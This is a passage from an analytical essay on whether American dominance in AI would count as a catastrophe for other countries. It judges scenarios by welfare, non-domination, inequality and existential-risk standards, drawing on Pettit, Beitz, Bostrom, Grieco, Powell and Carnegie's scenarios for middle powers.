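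The last assumption is that no rival has comparable AI. If China did, it could supply or protect countries that wanted to leave the American sphere. The United States and China might eventually settle into the separate spheres that Amodei fears, but until then other countries would have an alternative. Even a weaker rival might be able to protect them if defending a country were much easier than attacking it.

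These are good reasons to think that a lock-in lasting millions of years is unlikely to follow from an American lead alone. They are less reassuring about dominance lasting a century or two. Britain held power in India for about 190 years using sailing ships, telegraphs and the reluctant help of many people, and AI could be a more effective means of control than these even if it worked imperfectly.

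### Independent but permanently behind

If the leader kept the promise Davidson describes, it would claim most of the solar system and leave other countries to govern themselves. France, for example, would keep its elections, schools and courts. It could also be extraordinarily rich, since a thousandth of the sun's output is about 20 billion times as much energy as the whole world uses today. But it could never catch up with the leader, no matter how hard its people worked or how badly the leader governed itself.

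A permanent gap doesn't necessarily mean a loss of autonomy. Canada has always had a far smaller economy than the United States, one that GZERO Media compares in size to New York City's. Yet it refused to send troops to fight in Vietnam or to join the invasion of Iraq, and Canadians could also say no when President Trump began to talk about making their country the 51st state. Canada can refuse partly because Americans need its oil, electricity and metals, whereas a leader that controlled the solar system's resources would not need other countries' supplies.

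The Marshall Islands may be a better guide to that situation. They are an independent country with a seat at the United Nations. Under an agreement with the US, they receive money and their people can live and work in America. In return, the US is responsible for their defence and can keep other countries' armed forces out. The islanders mostly run their own affairs, and many of them value the arrangement. But the arrangement works because the US wants to keep its rivals out of that part of the Pacific, and without rivals it would have less reason to be generous.

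Owning shares in the leader's companies could make a permanent gap easier to live with. Norway's state investment fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares on behalf of fewer than six million people. If a follower owned a similar stake in the companies building in space, its income would grow with the leader's, and the gap would stop widening. But the stake would be safe only as long as the leader chose to respect foreign property, because a country unable to refuse the leader's demands couldn't stop it from cancelling the shares.

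So the middle case is stable only if the leader keeps choosing to leave others alone. It could be the mildest permanent outcome, or it could eventually give way to a worse one, and people living in it might have no way to tell which.

### Signs of a lock-in

American dominance in AI doesn't look locked in yet. Washington soon reversed its policies on both Fable and British testing of new models. When a government drops policies because companies, allies or its own citizens complain, that suggests the country's lead is an ordinary one, even if it is large.

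A much more worrying sign would be powers that a newly elected government could not take back. Governments already hand work to computers, but their successors can usually change the instructions. If Congress or a president put an AI system in charge of weapons or export licences and made its instructions impossible to amend, or let it approve its own replacements without human review, elections would no longer decide how the US used those powers.

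Whether dominance could be undone also depends partly on how many people must cooperate for the dominant country to enforce a demand. A naval blockade currently takes thousands of sailors, along with officials, mechanics and lawyers, any of whom can object or resign. If a few dozen people could run one, the country would face little of the internal resistance that has ended dominance before.

Other countries should watch whether the leader's advantage shrinks when it does badly. A long lead normally shrinks after a lost war, a deep recession or a decade of poor government. If the United States went through something like that and the others didn't gain on it at all, the conditions that produced its lead would no longer explain why it lasted.

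A leader that wants safety can let other countries inspect its AI in return for inspecting theirs. A leader that wants permanent dominance would more likely inspect others while refusing to let them in, and would stop even friendly democracies from building frontier AI under the same safety rules as its own companies. Exclusive claims in space would also suggest that it wants permanent dominance. Other countries would have to contest those claims early, while the leader still needed launch sites, materials or machines from Earth.

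## Which outcomes count as a catastrophe

Suppose that by 2050 the French are three times as rich as they are now, but France's share of world output has collapsed and no French government can refuse an American demand without intolerable consequences. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on the standard used to judge it. Someone who thinks about humanity's whole future, for example, might not consider it very important.

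### How well people live

Under a welfare standard, an outcome is bad only to the extent that people's lives go badly, so being poorer or weaker than another country isn't in itself a loss. The philosopher Peter Singer came close to this view in Cato Unbound's *What About Global Poverty?* (2006). He thought global economic equality was a fantasy, and said he would happily forget about it if doing so would get everyone to work together to end severe poverty.

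A richer but weaker France has not suffered a catastrophe by this standard, at least compared with France today, though it may have done badly compared with what it could have had. Leicht thinks life on the periphery sounds acceptable only because people fail to imagine how good life at the centre of the AI economy could be. He compares a country on the periphery to an eighteenth-century society that kept improving its sailing ships and houses but shut itself out of the Industrial Revolution. Its people would have been no worse off than their parents, but without modern medicine they would have gone on losing children at something like the rate of 1800, when about four in ten died before the age of five. The figure today is about one in 25.

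Economists often assume that each doubling of income adds about the same amount to a person's wellbeing. In Latham-Proença's central scenario, incomes in poor countries double about 2.4 times in 25 years, but would double 4.7 times if those countries adopted AI without delay. On that assumption, their people gain a lot but miss about half the wellbeing they could have gained. Singer, a utilitarian, sees no basic moral difference between harming people and failing to help them. He could call this a catastrophe for most of the world's states, but someone who thinks only actual harm counts could not.

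Welfare can also depend on power, because a weak country runs a greater risk of abuse. Suppose that relying on the leading country would triple French incomes, but with some chance that it would later turn hostile and cut them to a tenth of today's level. If doubling someone's income always adds as much welfare as halving it removes, the French should accept if that chance is below about one in three. These figures are invented and cover only income, but they suggest that someone who cares only about welfare could accept a lot of risk.

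### Living at another's mercy

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to that bargain even if the leader never abused its position. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defined freedom as non-domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices as he pleases, whether or not he ever does. A slave with a kind master may get his way every day, but only because the master allows it, so the slave has good reason to flatter him and speak carefully.

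Pettit later applied the idea to relations between countries. *The Globalized Republican Ideal* argues that everyone should belong to a free people, one whose members live without domination, and that no outsider should dominate that people, whether another state, a company or an international body. In *Just Freedom* (2014), he proposed testing whether a people can talk straight to other peoples without fear or deference. France would fail this test if a French minister cut a paragraph about American tax policy from a speech because she worried about losing access to AI, even if nobody in Washington had threatened anything.

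On this view, the remedy is to give weaker countries some control over how the strong one uses its power. Pettit favours international institutions that bind strong states, and alliances among weaker ones. Brookings gives middle powers similar advice for practical reasons. None of them can match American or Chinese AI alone, but together they could keep a meaningful say over the technology they use.

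The philosophers Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter disagree with Pettit. They argue that people become less free when others are likely to interfere with them, and that the mere power to interfere does not make anyone less free. If the United States were certain never to use its power over France, they would say that the French had lost no freedom. Pettit would answer that the French could still live as they liked only because the United States allowed it. More evidence about American intentions would not settle this disagreement.

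The standard also needs a threshold. The United States could already make Britain give way in 1956, so if any domination were a catastrophe, most countries would have been living in one for decades. People who call dominance in AI a catastrophe have to argue that it would make domination far more extensive. For example, the leader might be able to interfere in many more decisions, or lose almost nothing by doing so.

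A state's loss of independence does not always make its people less free. North Korea's independence mostly protects its rulers, and North Koreans might be less dominated if a foreign power could force those rulers to stop mistreating them. Pettit's argument is strongest for a democracy such as France, where the government answers to the people and they would lose control over it if the country lost its independence.

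### Reasons to object to inequality

Philosophers disagree about whether equality has value of its own, and many who want more equality within a country don't think the same principle applies across the world. In *Does global inequality matter?*, Charles Beitz (2001) therefore looks for reasons to object to inequality between countries that a person could accept without being an egalitarian. One is that many people are poor, which the welfare standard already covers. The others would still apply if everyone were comfortable.

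People can find it humiliating to live far below what others treat as normal. Adam Smith observed in *The Wealth of Nations* that a labourer in his day would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. If ordinary medicine, study and work came to require AI that Americans had and others didn't, the French could feel a similar shame even with incomes that would once have made them rich.

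Inequality can also weaken a people's ability to run its own affairs, sometimes without any threat. An American company's decision to automate accounting could change more French lives than a year of French legislation, even if the company never considered France. Beitz's point covers such cases, which Pettit's account may miss because it is mainly about one party's power over another.

Beitz's remaining reason is that political procedures become unfair when the parties are economically very unequal. In the International Monetary Fund, for example, the United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85%, so it can block them by itself. If AI made the American economy much larger, other countries would find it even harder to insist on equal treatment in such bodies.

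None of these reasons establishes a point at which inequality becomes a catastrophe. But they do show that the phrase "only an inequality" is misleading, because an inequality can be unjust and well worth resisting even if it ruins no one.

### Humanity's long-term potential

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord includes a world where people survive but can never escape a terrible form of society.

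This is a very demanding standard. The Second World War killed tens of millions of people and was not an existential catastrophe, because humanity recovered. France could lose its independence for a century, or for good, without destroying humanity's potential. So it is little comfort to hear that an outcome isn't existential. In a 2008 book, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković used a looser term, "global catastrophe", and suggested that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic damage would qualify.

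Bostrom's definition can even support an argument for dominance. He uses "singleton" to mean a world in which a single agency makes decisions at the highest level. That agency could be a world government or a dominant country. He thinks a singleton might be good or bad, because it could prevent wars and dangerous arms races but its mistakes might last for ever. Someone who thinks a race between equals is likely to end in extinction could prefer American dominance for that reason alone, even if it made France less free.

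The hard part is deciding what humanity's potential includes. Bostrom's catastrophes include "flawed realisation", in which humanity develops all the technology it can but ends up with a future far worse than it might have had. Whether a permanent American order would be that bad depends partly on how the Americans behaved and partly on what makes a future good. People who value comfort and safety could be satisfied with a future that people who value variety and self-rule would consider a terrible waste.

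### When a relative loss matters

Political scientists have argued for decades about a related question, which is whether governments care about how much they gain or about how much they gain compared with others. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that they care about both, since today's friend could be tomorrow's enemy. He expressed this in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

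In Grieco's formula, U = V − k(W − V), U is how much a government values an agreement, V is its own country's gain, W is the partner's gain, and k is how much the government minds the difference. Suppose an AI agreement gives France a gain of 2 and the United States a gain of 10. France values it at 2 − 8k, so it should sign if k is below 0.25. Grieco thought k would be smaller between old allies than between rivals, but never zero.

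Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) showed that a state could care only about its own gains and still worry about a partner's, if the partner can use those gains against it. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* explains that a country can spend the proceeds of trade on weapons instead of schools and hospitals, so a country offered a very lopsided deal may do better to refuse it.

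Suppose France has something worth 100 that a stronger country could take by force, but fighting for it would cost that country 150, so it doesn't try. France then signs a trade agreement worth 10 to itself. The stronger country gains much more from the agreement and buys weapons that reduce the cost of fighting to 50. Attacking is now profitable, so it does, and France ends up 90 worse off. If the cost had fallen only to 120, France could have kept its 10 and ignored what the other side gained.

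On Powell's account, falling behind becomes dangerous once it makes force worthwhile. His argument was about war, but it also applies reasonably well to economic threats, which nuclear weapons do little to deter.

Whether one country's dominance would be a catastrophe for the others depends heavily on what AI turns out to be good for. AI Frontiers points out that if AI is mainly valuable for military purposes, the great powers can keep their best systems to themselves. If it is mainly valuable for research and production, a country has to spread it through its own economy to benefit, and ideally through its allies' economies too. Other countries have more reason to worry about falling behind in the military case, because they would get few of the benefits and the leader could most easily turn its gains into force.

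Some things can't be shared. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post, gives the example of a 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed a line that China had largely imposed after the 1962 war. Goodwill followed, but China kept land that India wanted. Similarly, France and the United States could both benefit from a new cancer drug, but they could not both have the final say over who may use an AI model.

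Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains usually matter less when there are many states. If France buys American AI, it may fall further behind the United States but pull ahead of countries that don't buy it. This would be less reassuring if one country became so strong that France's position relative to the remaining countries hardly mattered.

### Five tests

These arguments suggest five things to look at when judging an outcome.

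- Absolute living standards are how long, healthy and prosperous people's lives are. It helps to compare them both with today's and with what people could have had.
- The direction of the gap is whether other countries are falling further behind the leader, keeping pace or catching up.
- The ability to refuse is whether a state can turn down the leader's demands at a bearable cost.
- Reversibility is whether people could undo the arrangement if they came to regret it.
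- The number of people affected can range from the population of one small state to everyone who will ever live.

Whether the gap is widening can depend on how it is measured. If French output rises from 70 to 140 while American output rises from 100 to 200, the difference doubles but the ratio stays the same. For military strength, the ratio is usually the better measure, because the two countries' weapons would be used against each other. On Powell's account, though, even a widening ratio is only a warning, and the harm comes later, if the leader can use its advantage to make threats.

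The number of people affected matters for every standard. About six and a half billion people, roughly four fifths of humanity, live outside the United States and China. If only the Marshall Islands lost the ability to refuse, about 40,000 people would be seriously wronged. If every country but one lost that ability, nearly everyone would live under a government they had no part in choosing. An arrangement that lasted a century would also affect more than ten billion people not yet born.

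### Carnegie's scenarios for middle powers

Together with Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, describes four worlds that a government might have to prepare for. They differ in how fast frontier AI improves and in what the three call the frontier premium, which is how much better the best systems are than open or otherwise cheap alternatives. Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large premium. The names of the others suggest how they fit the remaining combinations:

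| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

The two variables are partly connected. If progress depends on enormous amounts of computing power, for example, it may both be fast and favour the leader. The world could also move from one scenario to another.

With slow progress and a small premium, middle powers pass all five tests fairly easily. French firms can use models nearly as good as the best, so Washington gains little by cutting them off. Living standards rise, and the gap could narrow if France uses AI better than the United States does. Segal says middle powers hope that spreading AI through their economies will matter as much as inventing it, and in this scenario it would. Some countries might still do badly, especially poor ones without reliable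 electricity, but the leader's dominance wouldn't be the main cause.

If progress is fast and the premium is small, France can still refuse American demands, because it can get a good model elsewhere. The danger for France is adopting AI too slowly. When output elsewhere doubles every year, a country that takes two extra years to reorganise its hospitals and factories ends up far behind. The gap should be reversible in principle, since the technology is available, but that may not help people who lose their jobs in the meantime.

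Cheap copies of powerful AI would protect France against the United States, but this could also be the most dangerous outcome for humanity, because criminals and terrorists could use the copies too. Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if a technology let small groups cause enormous destruction, only much stronger policing and global government might prevent it. If AI is such a technology, people worried about extinction could reasonably prefer that the best AI stay far more capable than the cheap copies, even though most countries would then be less able to refuse the leading country's demands.

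Slow progress with a large premium would leave middle powers dependent but give them time. The French would probably be richer than today, but they might fail the test of being able to refuse, since their access to AI would depend on their relationship with Washington. Chatham House warns that countries aligning with an AI superpower may have to adopt its standards, rules and values even where their own people disagree. It also thinks alignment can be the most rational choice for a country facing an acute military threat. South Korea, for example, might willingly give up some independence from the United States to be safer from North Korea. As long as a dependent country could build its own leverage over ten or twenty years, the loss would be serious but hard to call a catastrophe.

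Chokepoint World comes closest to Leicht's fears. Winter-Levy and his colleagues imagine that one or a few companies develop systems that nobody else can easily copy. The companies learn to prevent distillation and keep their methods secret, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and even China falls rapidly behind. As models acquire greater military and hacking abilities, American security agencies push to limit who can use them. Allies may negotiate some access for their governments, but the public gets much less.

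The authors see the beginnings of this in the June 2026 ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models. The US government also temporarily barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.

Living standards could still rise in Chokepoint World, because American firms would want to sell medicines and machines even if they couldn't sell the AI that designed them. But the gap would widen, and most countries would lose autonomy because they would find it hard to refuse American demands. Americans might lose autonomy too if the company became more powerful than their government. The change might also be irreversible. Segal thinks middle powers will never catch up if AI can rapidly improve itself and still needs huge amounts of energy, computing power and money.

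A government doesn't know which of these worlds it will get. Winter-Levy and his co-authors recommend finding a chokepoint in the supply chain, which would be useful in almost any of them and most useful where AI threatens middle powers most. In terms of the tests, protecting the ability to refuse comes first in their advice. Someone who cared only about welfare might hesitate if the money spent on chip equipment could save more lives in hospitals. But leverage can protect welfare too, by securing access to the leader's AI.

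### A kind country that produces 99% of everything

To separate the standards more clearly, suppose that the United States produces 99% of world output and treats everyone else kindly, and that output in the rest of the world has quadrupled. Output per person outside the US would then be about $46,000, somewhat less than in France today. American output would be more than a thousand times its present level, and the average American would produce over 2,000 times as much as the average foreigner.

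The imagined world could be the best so far by the standard of welfare. In 2024 the US gave about 0.2% of its national income in foreign aid. The same percentage in the imagined world would raise everyone else's income by about a fifth, and 1% would nearly double it. If the dominant country were generous, it could end severe poverty with a sum its citizens would hardly notice.

Pettit would see almost complete domination in the 99% world. At present, American companies have a lot to lose by offending the rest of the world. Forethought advises middle powers to adopt frontier AI widely, because AI companies would then lose more by cutting them off, and suggests buying shares in those companies once they go public. In the 99% world, however, all foreign customers together would account for 1% of output, so the US would lose very little by cutting them off. The shares would give other countries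 an income only while the US chose to respect foreign property.

Most of Beitz's reasons apply too. People in other countries would live well partly on gifts, which some would find humiliating. Their governments could pass laws, but American decisions would affect their lives far more than those laws would. In any negotiation with these countries, the United States would have 99% of the world economy behind it.

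The effect on humanity's potential depends on whether anyone could later change the arrangement, because even a well-meaning government can be wrong. Many people in Britain in 1800 thought their country humane and enlightened, but it still traded in slaves and women could not vote. If its government had been able to make those values permanent while keeping everyone fed, it would have locked in a terrible mistake without meaning any harm. A government today could be making mistakes that it can't yet see. If later generations of Americans or foreigners could correct them, the 99% world need not be an existential catastrophe, and it might be safer than a world of armed rivals.

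A kind country could reduce its dominance by giving the others AI good enough to defend themselves, putting part of its wealth under their control, or accepting inspections by bodies it could not overrule. It might refuse because some governments would misuse what it gave them, which would be a fair concern about North Korea. The United States would have a harder time explaining why it refused to give Denmark or Canada any real protection against a less kind American government.

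### Where the standards agree and where they part

The table applies the four standards to several outcomes, including three versions of one country's rule:

| Outcome | Welfare | Non-domination | Beitz's reasons | Humanity's potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, small frontier premium | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | Objectionable where poor countries fall behind | No catastrophe |
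| Chokepoint World, with few American demands | No catastrophe for middle powers, disputed for poor countries | Catastrophe for most states, if the domination is extensive | Seriously objectionable | No catastrophe unless it becomes permanent and much worse |
| A kind country produces 99% of output for a century | A great success | Catastrophe for all other states | Seriously objectionable | No catastrophe |
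| The same country makes its rule permanent | A success while the kindness lasts | Permanent catastrophe for all other states | Seriously objectionable, for good | Possibly a catastrophe for humanity |
| A cruel country rules for a century and then falls | Catastrophe for most states | Catastrophe for most states | Seriously objectionable | No catastrophe if humanity recovers |
| An AI that nobody controls rules everyone badly for ever | Catastrophe for humanity | Catastrophe for humanity | Seriously objectionable | Catastrophe for humanity |

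The four standards agree about the worst outcome and, except on the position of poor countries, about the mildest. They disagree most about a powerful country that treats others well. Reed is judging how people live when he says "kind of fine", while Leicht is mostly judging who gets a say, so each could be right by his own standard.

A cruel empire that lasted a hundred years would be a catastrophe in any ordinary sense, though not an existential one. People concerned only with existential risks may overlook such an empire, and using "catastrophe" for any loss of national influence makes it harder to describe.

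Someone unsure which standard is right has good reason to give extra weight to whether a choice can be reversed. If France accepts dependence for the sake of better medicine and later decides that self-government mattered more, it can correct the mistake only if it is still able to end that dependence. If it chooses independence and then finds that too many people are dying of diseases American AI could cure, it can change course only if the Americans are still willing to sell.
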